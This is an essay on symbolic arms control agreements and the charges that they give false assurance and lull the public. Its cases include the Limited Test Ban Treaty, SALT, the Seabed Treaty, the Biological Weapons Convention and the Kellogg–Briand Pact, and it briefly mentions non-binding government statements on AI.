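# False assurance and lulling effects of symbolic arms control agreements

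## The critique and the agreements it is aimed at

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to make war between them less likely, or less destructive if it comes. The best-known examples are the nuclear agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached from the 1960s onward, which covered where they could test weapons, how many missiles they could keep and what defences they could build. Some of these agreements required very little. A symbolic agreement requires its parties to do little or nothing they would not have done anyway, and critics have long held that such agreements do harm in three ways: they take the place of real restraint, use up political support that a better measure would need, and lead the public and officials to relax while the danger remains. Since 2023 governments have been issuing statements of intent about artificial intelligence (AI), and these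 criticisms, if they hold for treaties, may hold for those statements too.

### What arms control is, and who has to approve it

Disarmament, the older term, literally means getting rid of weapons altogether, although diplomats and the United Nations use it for almost any measure that limits them. In *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the historian Richard Dean Burns traces the newer term, arms control, to specialists of the early 1950s who thought "disarmament" vague and utopian. Most of them wanted to make nuclear deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening retaliation) safer and more stable, and only occasionally sought cuts. The U.S. Code's chapter *Arms Control and Disarmament* gives the two terms a single definition, which covers everything from inspecting armed forces to eliminating them, provided it happens under an international agreement.

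Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, distinguishes three legal forms that such commitments can take. A treaty binds the country under international law, and the president can ratify it only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. An executive agreement also binds the country, but the president makes it without that vote, sometimes with the backing of an ordinary act of Congress. A non-binding instrument creates no legal duty, though Mulligan adds that it can carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". A declaratory commitment is a non-binding instrument that publicly states an intention, usually with no means of verification.

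A president cannot always choose the form of an arms control agreement freely. The U.S. Code's section *Policy formulation* forbids any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the United States to limit its forces "in a militarily significant manner", unless it goes through the treaty process or Congress passes further legislation. Binding commitments to significant limits therefore need more people's agreement than smaller ones do. A president who wants to avoid seeking that agreement can accept minor limits or make a commitment that isn't binding.

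The agreements that matter most to the argument are these:

- 1963: The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT), which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground.
- 1972: In SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the two superpowers froze their numbers of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles.
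- 1972: The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, from the same talks, barred both countries from building a nationwide defence against missiles.
- 1979: SALT II added limits on warheads and some modest limits on modernization, but the United States never ratified it.
- Since 2023: Governments have made a series of non-binding statements on AI, among them a November 2026 understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on human involvement in military decisions, which, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, appeared in no written statement after the talks.

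### The three charges

Critics often run the charges together. Each has its own premises, though, and each can fail at a different place. The substitution charge goes like this:

1. A stronger measure against the same danger was within reach.
2. The weak agreement made the stronger one less likely, for instance by satisfying enough of the people who were demanding action.
3. That lost chance was worth more than whatever the weak agreement achieved.
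4. Therefore the weak agreement left the danger greater than it would otherwise have been.

The third premise is, in principle, a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a full ban would remove ten times as much danger as a partial one. A partial ban that lowers the chance of a full one from 30 percent to 10 percent does harm on balance, but one that lowers it only to 25 percent does good. A critic therefore has to show how much the weak agreement reduced the chance of a stronger one. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

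In a second form of substitution, the parties stop the banned activity and move the same effort into something the agreement permits. This can happen even if no stronger agreement was on offer. A lecture to State Department trainees, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives SALT I as a possible case. SALT I capped the number of missiles, but both sides still wanted to hit more targets, so they invested in putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile (MIRVs). Placing such missiles in silos makes a first strike more tempting, because one incoming warhead can destroy several at once. On this account, the cap left the arms race more dangerous than before. The lecturer said only that this "could be argued", and caution seems right. Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984), a study of the domestic obstacles to arms control, reports that Defense Secretary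 Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, strongly opposed a ban on MIRVs during the SALT I talks, so the Pentagon already wanted these weapons before the cap existed.

The charge of political cost is about political capital, the limited support, attention and concessions a government can use to get a measure approved.

1. Even a minor agreement uses up political capital, because people who can block it ask for something in return.
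2. The government could have spent that capital on something that did more for security.
3. Therefore the minor agreement cost more than it was worth.

American rules make the first premise easy to believe. Thirty-four of a hundred senators can stop a treaty, and Miller finds that critics inside the government "will usually have to be paid" for their public support. For SALT I, Laird and the Joint Chiefs made a broad modernization of strategic forces a fairly explicit condition of their support. The second premise is much harder to establish. A president who gives up a small treaty does not automatically gain votes for a large one, because senators' votes can't be saved from one treaty to the next.

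That leaves lulling:

1. The agreement leads people to believe that the danger has fallen by more than it has.
2. Because they believe this, they cut back on things that were protecting them, such as military spending, intelligence work or protest.
3. What they gave up had protected them better than the agreement does.
4. Therefore they are less safe than they would have been without it.

The belief in the first premise is false assurance, and the change in conduct in the second is the lulling effect. One can occur without the other, since people can be overconfident about a treaty and still spend and protest as before. The Hudson Institute lecturer conceded that a government might knowingly accept a weak deal, and saw the problem as "mistaking a weak system for a strong one". If he is right, describing a weak agreement honestly removes much of the danger, and the criticism applies at least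 as much to how leaders present an agreement as to what it contains.

Any one of these charges can be true while the other two are false. Two suspicious rivals who cap their missiles and then spend heavily on warheads have substituted one weapon for another, but neither has relaxed. A president who promises new weapons programmes to win votes for a small treaty may give up a great deal politically, even though no stronger treaty was available and nobody mistakes the small one for a triumph. A joint declaration that needs no legislative vote could lull the public while requiring the government to give up almost nothing politically, when the rival government would have refused anything stronger.

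The charges also conflict in one respect. If winning approval for a treaty requires a larger military programme, then evidence of that concession is also evidence that the treaty did not weaken the military. A critic can still make both complaints, but needs different facts to support each.

### Hawks and disarmers

Hawks and disarmers agree on little else, but both charge that symbolic arms control agreements lull people into a false sense of security. Hawks, who trust in military strength, fear that their country will lower its guard toward a rival. Disarmers, who want to cut nuclear weapons deeply or abolish them, fear that citizens will stop pressing their own government.

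Witnesses at the Senate hearings on the LTBT were already making the hawkish version of the argument in full. Michael Krepon collected some of their testimony in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014). Robert Strausz-Hupé, who had advocated freeing Eastern Europe from Soviet domination, saw one of the treaty's greatest dangers in "the psychological atmosphere which it has generated", a sense of moving step by step toward détente. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty, but he told senators that the Chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "a euphoria in the West" that would reduce vigilance over time. The argument is that democracies are more vulnerable to this effect because their voters can demand lower military spending once they feel safe, while subjects of a dictatorship cannot. When Ronald Reagan was considering treaties with Moscow,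 the editor Norman Podhoretz accordingly predicted "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side". The Committee on the Present Danger campaigned on similar fears in the 1970s, and writers at the National Institute for Public Policy continue the tradition. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls it naïve to expect such agreements to reduce the risk of war, and a contributor to the institute's *Proceedings September 2025* (2026) claims that in hostile times arms control is irrelevant at best and otherwise damaging. Those claims are broader than lulling, since an agreement could be useless without making anyone less vigilant.

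Burns writes that literal disarmers dismissed arms control as a chimera and held out for general and complete disarmament. SALT gave their complaint more substance. By Miller's account, the United States doubled its deployed nuclear warheads between 1971 and 1980 and the Soviet Union tripled its own, while the two were negotiating limits. Many liberals concluded that the talks "simply legitimized the continuing arms race", and many conservatives concluded that they camouflaged a Soviet buildup. Talks that legitimize the arms race can also lull the public, because people who believe that experts have it under control have less reason to protest against it.

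However, Maurer (2018) observes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that advocates of disarmament often back limited measures, as long as they can see them as steps in a longer programme. Many praised the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though it covered only land-based missiles of certain ranges in two countries. According to Maurer, the people most sceptical of partial measures are those who see arms control as a way to keep the military balance stable. They regard a partial fix as a missed chance to solve the whole technical problem.

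The two versions need different evidence. The hawk's version requires evidence that an agreement caused military spending, readiness or the will to answer violations to fall on the democratic side but not on the other. The disarmer's version requires evidence that a movement's membership, donations and demonstrations fell after the signing while the activity it opposed continued, as nuclear testing did underground after 1963. A rise in military spending after a treaty therefore counts against the hawk, but a disarmer may argue that a quiet public allowed it. Both could be partly right if officials stayed alert while protesters stopped campaigning.

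Timing alone settles neither case, as the period between the world wars shows. After 1945 several American leaders blamed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s for leaving the country weak against Japan. Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, complained that the United States had not even built all the ships the treaties allowed. Burns points out that Congress and the public had been unwilling to pay for the ships in the first place, and that Presidents Coolidge and Hoover cared more about balancing the budget. In his view, this reluctance to spend helped produce the treaties. To use the period as evidence of lulling, a hawk has to show that Congress would have paid for the ships if there had been no treaties.

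### The case for small agreements

Defenders of small agreements reply that such agreements can bring a real benefit and may be all anyone can get. The LTBT is their best example of the second point. Miller reports that President Kennedy wanted a comprehensive test ban but settled for less because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and believed the Senate would reject a treaty without their support. If Kennedy was right, the first premise of the substitution charge is false, at least for 1963, because there was no stronger treaty for the LTBT to displace.

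The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) concedes to the critics that Cold War agreements "rarely forced either side to accept significant changes" in its planned nuclear forces. But it adds that the negotiations were often one of the few channels of communication between Washington and Moscow. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the main purpose of these agreements was to prevent war by settling political disputes. In his account, the LTBT carried an unwritten bargain that West Germany would stay without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. Counting only warheads and tests would miss the benefit of such a bargain, but the benefit is also easy to claim because an implicit understanding is difficult to check.

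Non-binding measures also have defenders. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) reports that during the 1990s many former champions of binding treaties decided that voluntary transparency and joint projects to reduce the nuclear threat would bring results faster than long negotiations followed by a ratification fight. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* is more guarded, saying that agreed norms of behaviour could foster stability, but "less concretely" than verifiable limits on weapons.

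Henry Kissinger answered the lulling charge when he briefed members of Congress on SALT I. Krepon quotes him as saying that the deepest question was "whether we can trust ourselves", and that a country should not have to keep up tension merely to do what its survival requires. This is a good argument about how a nation ought to behave, but it does not settle Taylor's worry about how a nation would behave.

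Much of the disagreement arises because critics tend to compare a small agreement with the stronger one they wanted, while defenders compare it with no agreement at all. Which comparison is fair depends on what the other government, the generals and the senators would have accepted at the time, so the answer may differ for a test ban, a missile ceiling and a statement about AI. Despite his warnings, the Hudson Institute lecturer told his audience that these are "empirical matters" and that nobody can settle them in advance.

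## What makes an arms control agreement symbolic

Calling an arms control agreement symbolic means claiming that states would have behaved much the same without it. This doesn't depend on the agreement's form, since a long, solemn and legally binding treaty can require nothing of anyone and a short announcement can end a whole weapons programme. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), an article about why states keep their treaties, offers the most useful way to measure how much an agreement changes.

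### Depth

An agreement is symbolic if its depth is close to zero. Downs and his co-authors define depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is easier to estimate than the ideal measure, which is the share an agreement captures of everything the parties could gain by cooperating perfectly, because nobody knows what perfect cooperation would bring.

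Even measuring depth requires a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. The article offers two rough baselines, the situation on the day of signing and the trend in the years before it, and they can give different answers. If a country has 1,000 missiles and has been adding 100 a year, a five-year treaty that caps it at 1,000 has no depth relative to the current arsenal but a depth of 500 missiles relative to the trend. A cap of 1,500 has no depth on either baseline.

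By these standards the SALT agreements of the 1970s were shallow. Downs and colleagues point out that SALT I froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, let the Soviet Union finish those it had started, and allowed both sides more submarine-based missiles. SALT II did require cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985 and, counting cruise missiles, a 50 to 70 percent increase in total nuclear weapons. The START treaty of 1991 looks much deeper, since it cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues hesitate to call it deep, because the baseline is the behaviour of the Soviet Union, which soon ceased to exist, and its successor might have cut its arsenal anyway.

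A treaty's depth can also change after it is signed. When the two superpowers signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, neither had the technology or the money for a nationwide missile defence, so the ban required them to give up little. As the technology improved, the same ban prohibited something the United States increasingly wanted. Downs and colleagues reason that a treaty which grows deeper without stronger enforcement should face increasing violations by its most powerful party, and in 1996 they thought this appeared to have happened already with the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

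### Why good compliance can mislead

Downs and his co-authors disagreed with a group of scholars they called the managerial school. These scholars had observed that states generally keep their treaties even though almost nobody punishes violators. They concluded that governments should treat breaches as problems to sort out through consultation, technical help and openness, and should worry less about enforcement.

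The article compares treaty compliance to the performance of school orchestras. In its hypothetical example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her own district's orchestras switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A clean compliance record may therefore show that states honour whatever they sign, or only that they sign agreements requiring what they would have done anyway.

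A simple model of trade shows why deeper agreements are harder to keep. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. The threat that the victim will return to high tariffs for a while deters cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. In the article's example, a 5 percent cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment, while a cut of about 37 percent requires the threat of permanent punishment. No threat of this kind can sustain a larger cut. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern explains why governments that are unwilling to punish each other end up with modest treaties and excellent compliance.

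One of the best illustrations comes from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), the leading statement of the opposing, managerial view. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Their case for the managerial view has three parts that bear on symbolic agreements. First, negotiating a treaty takes years of argument within and between governments, during which they "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". If so, a treaty may look shallow when it is signed because the talks have already changed what the parties want. Second, a loose agreement may begin "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem", even if critics dismiss it as the lowest common denominator. Third, a treaty changes the meaning of an act. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence with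 no treaty in force, the United States would have responded with a suitable military or political move, whereas building the same defence in breach of the ABM Treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction across the board.

These are reasonable points, but none of them makes the compliance record good evidence. Anyone who defends a loose agreement by what it led to has to show what that was. Downs and colleagues claim less than critics of arms control sometimes attribute to them. They see nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, call several of them valuable, and accept that new technology or new ideas can make deep cooperation possible with little enforcement. Showing that an agreement is shallow establishes that it changed little. It takes separate evidence to show that the agreement also did harm, by displacing something better or making people careless.

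### Five ways for an agreement to be weak

Critics use "symbolic", "toothless" and "unenforceable" almost interchangeably, which runs together at least five properties:

- Shallow: the parties would have done much the same without it.
- Narrow: it covers few weapons, places or countries.
- Non-binding: it creates no legal duty.
- Unverified: the parties have no reliable way to check on each other.
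- Cheap to leave: a party can quit without losing much.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was narrow, but it had none of the other weaknesses. It was legally binding, it made both sides destroy the missiles it covered, and inspectors checked the result on site. A country that quit would have had to build new missiles before it gained anything.

A commitment can also be deep without being legally binding. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme, and the government agreed to dispose of its stocks, more than two years before there was a treaty on the subject. This was a unilateral announcement, not an agreement, but few arms control treaties have required as much of the United States.

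In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues divide legal form into obligation (whether a rule binds), precision (how clearly it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether outsiders have authority to apply it), and argue that each can vary independently. They describe the LTBT as binding and quite precise, though it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding.

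The consequences of leaving a treaty are harder to judge from its text. Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, quotes the exit clause of the LTBT, which lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Withdrawal on those terms looks easy, yet twenty years later neither superpower had used the clause. The ABM Treaty is a less comforting example. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, points out that the American withdrawal was followed by the Moscow Treaty, which reduced American and Russian offensive forces. Leaving openly did not bring the general rupture that Chayes and Chayes expected from a secret or flagrant breach.

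A weak design does not prove bad faith, because governments that sincerely intend to comply may still leave out inspections or formal penalties. Guzman explains in *The Design of International Agreements* that the features which make a promise more credible also increase the parties' losses when someone breaks it. Governments weigh the added credibility against those greater losses.

### Three questions to ask of any agreement

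Three questions separate these properties well enough for most cases.

1. What would the parties have done without the agreement?
2. What permitted activity does the same job as the banned one?
3. Could a breach be seen?

Only the answer to the first question decides whether an agreement is symbolic. The second question is about substitution, and the third helps to show how far anyone should rely on the agreement. An agreement can do well on one question and badly on another, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty did by ending atmospheric tests while underground tests continued.

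### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

Fifteen countries signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in Paris in August 1928, and nearly every other state joined later. The parties renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", but the pact did not require them to scrap any weapons, and it had no inspectors or penalties.

Most of the signatories were not planning a war in 1928, so they could carry on as before. Japan was soon an exception. It seized Manchuria in 1931 and attacked Shanghai in 1932, and by the end of the decade much of the world was at war. Measuring depth from the text is a problem here, because a ban on war, taken literally, is about as deep as an agreement can get. Downs and colleagues measure depth by what a treaty requires, though they acknowledge that it may achieve much less. For a sweeping pledge, it makes more sense to ask whether any government changed a war plan, a budget or a deployment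 because of it.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact banned aggressive war but let governments fight in self-defense, which is what Japan claimed to be doing in Manchuria. Other governments could easily see the invasion, but the pact did not commit them to respond. Downs and colleagues, drawing on the strategist Fred Iklé, argue that transparency matters mostly because of the reaction it provokes.

Spring (1999) treats the pact as a case of lulling as well as failure in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper urging the Senate to reject the test ban. He writes that Americans kept an unfounded faith in the pact until the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. His own chronology makes this doubtful, since he also reports that President Roosevelt asked for a billion dollars for the navy and began serious rearmament three years before the attack.

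### The Seabed Treaty

By the late 1960s, advances in ocean technology had raised the possibility that countries would put nuclear weapons on the sea floor. Nixon wanted a treaty that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", as he put it in a March 1969 message quoted in *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the initial Soviet draft would have completely demilitarized the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal limit and opened all installations there to other parties on a reciprocal basis. The initial American draft banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

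The final treaty followed the narrower American approach, with the 12-mile zone. The UN General Assembly approved it in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. It opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972.

The superpowers would very probably have behaved the same way without the Seabed Treaty. Downs and colleagues group it with the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, and note that neither country had cost-effective plans for major weapons in these places, or a mission that called for them. The obvious substitute for weapons on the seabed was the missile submarine, which also keeps nuclear weapons under the sea and can move them around, and the treaty did not restrict submarines. Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* explains that each country does its own verification by observing what others do outside their coastal zones, but there has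 been little to observe. Downs and colleagues cite a finding of no reported deviation from any of the three treaties in four decades, and consider this unremarkable because the treaties required so little.

Jacobson judges the same record more generously, counting these treaties among the real achievements of arms control because they "precluded" the superpowers from deploying nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in space and on the deep seabed. That is legally correct. A ban on a weapon nobody wants also works as insurance, because it is much easier to negotiate before any navy or manufacturer has a stake in the weapon. The ABM Treaty shows that such insurance can become important. But insurance has value only if there was some chance of the event it covers, and Downs and colleagues found no sign by 1996 that the seabed had become more attractive for deployment.

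The narrow treaty may have displaced a deeper one, since the Soviet draft contained stronger terms. It is unclear whether those terms were achievable, because the United States never accepted them and a government can safely propose sweeping terms that it expects its rival to refuse.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans the possession of an entire class of weapons, including toxins (poisons that living things produce). No other arms control agreement of the period required more of a state that wanted such weapons.

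How much the Biological Weapons Convention required in practice depended on the state. The United States had already renounced its programme, so the convention mostly turned a policy into a legal duty, and the country complied. The convention required a larger change from the Soviet Union, which violated it by keeping a secret programme that Russia inherited and President Yeltsin renounced in 1992. Downs and colleagues would predict such a violation of a demanding treaty with no enforcement. A single figure for a treaty's depth can therefore hide a large difference between the parties.

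The convention allows work with germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes. Vaccine research uses many of the same skills and much of the same equipment as weapons work, so it can provide cover for a weapons programme. The convention also has no means of confirming that a country has destroyed its stocks or is not building new ones. Spring cites Iraq, where years of intrusive UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War failed to produce a full account of the biological programme. So it is not clear that an inspection clause would have solved the problem.

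The convention was a deep promise that one of the main parties broke, so it was not symbolic by the definition used here. It could still create false assurance, arguably more than the Seabed Treaty could, because the danger it was meant to remove was real. Spring concedes that the convention was, in his view, less deceptive than a test ban with an elaborate monitoring system would be. Everyone could see that cheating on the convention was possible, whereas people might take a monitoring system's failure to detect violations as proof that there were none. That is plausible for officials who have read the text, but members of the public who hear only that governments have banned germ weapons may not know that no one is checking.

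### Can a symbol change behaviour?

Measuring an agreement's depth at signing misses any effects that develop slowly. Defenders of symbolic agreements say that a public promise can establish a norm, a shared expectation about what decent states do, and that the norm may later restrain governments that the text could not. Their most striking example is the Kellogg–Briand Pact. It failed to stop any of the wars of the 1930s, but the Nuremberg tribunal relied on it when convicting German leaders of waging aggressive war.

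Dodge scorns such hopes. She argues that the United States follows treaties to the letter and holds back programmes that would violate even their "spirit", while adversaries ignore agreements whenever they become inconvenient. If she is right, norms do have an effect, but only on one side. An agreement that led the Pentagon to give up a weapon it wanted was not shallow for the United States, even if it was for Moscow.

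The best evidence that an agreement is more than symbolic would be internal records in which officials reject an option they otherwise favoured and give the agreement as their reason. Restraint that continues after the banned activity becomes useful would also be strong evidence, as would a harsher response to a violation than the same act drew before the agreement. If the claim is that a small agreement leads to a larger one, a larger one should have followed, and its negotiators should have built on the first. The Seabed Treaty does poorly on this last test. Its preamble, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, describes it as "a step towards" keeping the arms race off the seabed and towards general disarmament, and promises further negotiations. According to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the parties held review conferences in 1983 and 1989, and in 1992 the Conference on Disarmament decided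 that more were unnecessary.

Long lists of signatories and years without a violation prove much less, as the orchestra story shows. Secrecy is also ambiguous evidence. The Soviet Union worked hard to hide its biological weapons. It may have feared the shame of exposure, but it may equally have wanted to keep a military advantage and avoid giving the United States a reason to restart its own programme.

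## How the 1963 test ban moved nuclear testing underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the open air, but both countries kept testing underground for almost three more decades. Critics say the treaty moved testing to a place where fewer people noticed it, and that it took the place of a comprehensive ban, which would have ended underground tests as well. Researchers can check the first claim against official lists of tests, but the second depends on what Washington and Moscow would have accepted in 1963 and afterward.

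### What the treaty banned

The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, not only weapons tests, in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets them off. Bechhoefer (1973), a lawyer and former State Department official, explains in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* that the drafters did not permit all underground tests because a country could have put a bomb three feet down, covered it with a shovelful of dirt and produced as much radioactivity as an open-air test. He adds that the rule favours large countries, since debris from the middle of Siberia is much less likely to reach a border than debris from the Isthmus of Panama.

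The treaty has no expiry date. It requires no on-site inspections because each side could detect explosions in the three banned environments with its own instruments. In the preamble, the parties said they were also seeking "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and would continue negotiating to that end.

### The argument over inspections

Underground tests stayed legal mainly because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union saw such visits as a cover for spying.

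In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, with on-site inspections, could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15.) Formal negotiations began that October, and all three nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked. But according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American delegation soon reported that small explosions were harder to identify than the scientists had thought. It also reported that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed all this as an attempt to prevent agreement. Burr and Montford write in their collection of declassified documents, *The Making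 of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), that the new American information on distinguishing tests from earthquakes later turned out to be wrong.

The number of inspections allowed each year in the Soviet Union came to stand for the whole dispute:

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to late 1962 | Fewer, with no agreed figure | None |
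| Winter and spring 1962–63 | 8 to 10, then 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No new offer | None |

By early 1963 the two sides were only four or five visits a year apart. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if they could agree on the arrangements. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader proposed it. According to the National Academies, Kennedy faced strong opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress, while Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three.

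Even a deal on five inspections might not have been enough. The United States wanted eight to ten automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, and Moscow offered three. The two sides also had not agreed on what inspectors could do once they arrived. Khrushchev had another reason to keep inspectors out. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position".

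In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty banning tests only in the three environments that needed no inspection. The Soviet Union rejected it because it would let underground testing continue. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a limited ban. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15. The negotiators barely discussed a comprehensive ban and had a text within ten days. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, after Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff safeguards that included a vigorous programme of underground tests.

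### More tests, or the same tests somewhere else?

The official American list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives a count for every year. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests*, count 215 American tests in the atmosphere or under water and 116 underground before the treaty. For the Soviet Union, the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces the official Russian totals of 219 tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water and 496 underground. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, counts 221 Soviet tests before the treaty and calls them all atmospheric, but the official totals show that two must have been underground. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* gives counts for five-year periods.

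Adding and subtracting these figures gives a rough comparison of about ten years before the treaty with ten years after. The American figures include joint tests with Britain. The later Soviet period starts in 1966 because the five-year count for 1961–65 includes tests from both before and after the treaty.

| Country and period | Atmosphere, space or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
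| United States, 1953–62 | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| United States, 1964–73 | 0 | 392 | 392 |
| Soviet Union, 1953 to the treaty | 216 | 2 | 218 |
| Soviet Union, 1966–75 | 0 | 191 | 191 |

The American total rose by 45 percent, mostly because the decade before the treaty included a long pause in testing. The increase therefore supports the critics less strongly than it appears to. Under the moratorium, the United States did no testing between the end of October 1958 and the middle of September 1961. It averaged about 38 tests a year in the seven or so years of that decade when it was testing, and 39 a year in the decade after the treaty. The choice of years matters a great deal. The American rate after the treaty was roughly double the average for the whole period from 1945 to the treaty, but less than half the 1962 total of 98 tests. Norris and Cochran attribute the rush of 1962 to the expectation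 that a ban was coming.

The Soviet total fell slightly, and the drop is larger if the moratorium years are excluded. Both countries mainly changed where they tested. The United States had begun this shift before the treaty. It had already carried out more than a hundred underground tests, and it set off its last atmospheric explosion in November 1962, nine months before the signing. The Soviet Union had moved much less of its testing underground by then.

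The total explosive force of nuclear tests fell steeply. Atomic Archive's figures add up to about 254 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) for Soviet tests in 1956–65 and about 28 megatons for 1966–75. Norris and Cochran estimate that all American tests to 1992 totaled 180 megatons, with 141 megatons coming from atmospheric tests, almost all between 1952 and 1962. That leaves around 39 megatons for all American underground tests combined.

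Counting tests understates the number of devices the Soviet Union exploded, which favours the critics. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* explains that the official Russian list treats several explosions as a single test if they were within two kilometres and a tenth of a second of each other. The 715 Soviet tests therefore involved 969 devices. However, 156 of those tests were for civilian purposes, and not all of the rest led to a new weapon.

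### What a shaft could and could not replace

Underground tests were enough to develop most of the warheads that mattered after 1963. The key improvement was more explosive force for less weight, because a missile can carry several warheads only if each is light. Designers could measure the force of a new device underground as well as in the atmosphere. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators in August 1963 that the United States could also use underground testing to develop warheads for missile defence and "penetration aids", the decoys and other devices that help a missile get past an enemy's defences.

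McNamara presented the move underground as a reason to support the treaty. Underground tests were harder and more expensive, and the Americans had more experience with them, so he expected the treaty to slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". He added that a properly inspected comprehensive ban would do this even better.

Some tests could not be done underground. The Soviet Union had set off a 57-megaton bomb in the atmosphere in 1961, but the largest underground explosion at its Arctic test site, which Khalturin dates to September 1973, was about 4.2 megatons. In 1962, an American explosion 400 kilometres up damaged satellites at great distances, an effect that underground tests could not reproduce. This limited work on missile defence, since engineers could test an interceptor's warhead underground but could not watch it explode among incoming missiles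 at the edge of space. The physicist DeWitt (1983), a critic of nuclear testing who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, pointed out that a proposed laser powered by a nuclear bomb would also need a test in space before it could become a weapon.

The treaty did restrict weapons development, but mostly for weapons the United States could do without. McNamara said that the country could build a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without further testing, and that smaller, more accurate weapons were far more efficient. This does not show that the treaty caused the multiple-warhead missiles that followed, since without it designers could have tested the same warheads underground, in the atmosphere or both. Critics can fairly say that the treaty allowed the underground tests designers needed, which a comprehensive ban would have prohibited.

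### Radioactive leaks

Underground tests sometimes vented, releasing radioactive gas and particles through cracks in the ground. On January 15, 1965, less than eighteen months after the treaty was signed, a Soviet test sent debris across the border, and the US Air Force collected it in the Far East. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who essentially denied that any debris had left the country.

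The two governments had never settled what the debris clause meant. The National Security Archive found that Moscow read it as a ban on particles crossing a border, while Washington also counted gases. Both countries had leaks. In 1966 an American test called Pin Stripe sent a radioactive cloud toward the Midwest, and officials put a herd of Nevada dairy cows on dry feed, though the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that there was no health risk. In December 1970 the Baneberry test sent a cloud 8,000 feet up, and radiation reached a camp where hundreds of workers were stationed. Canada detected particles from the test. The United States suspended underground testing for six months and worked hard to prevent another leak.

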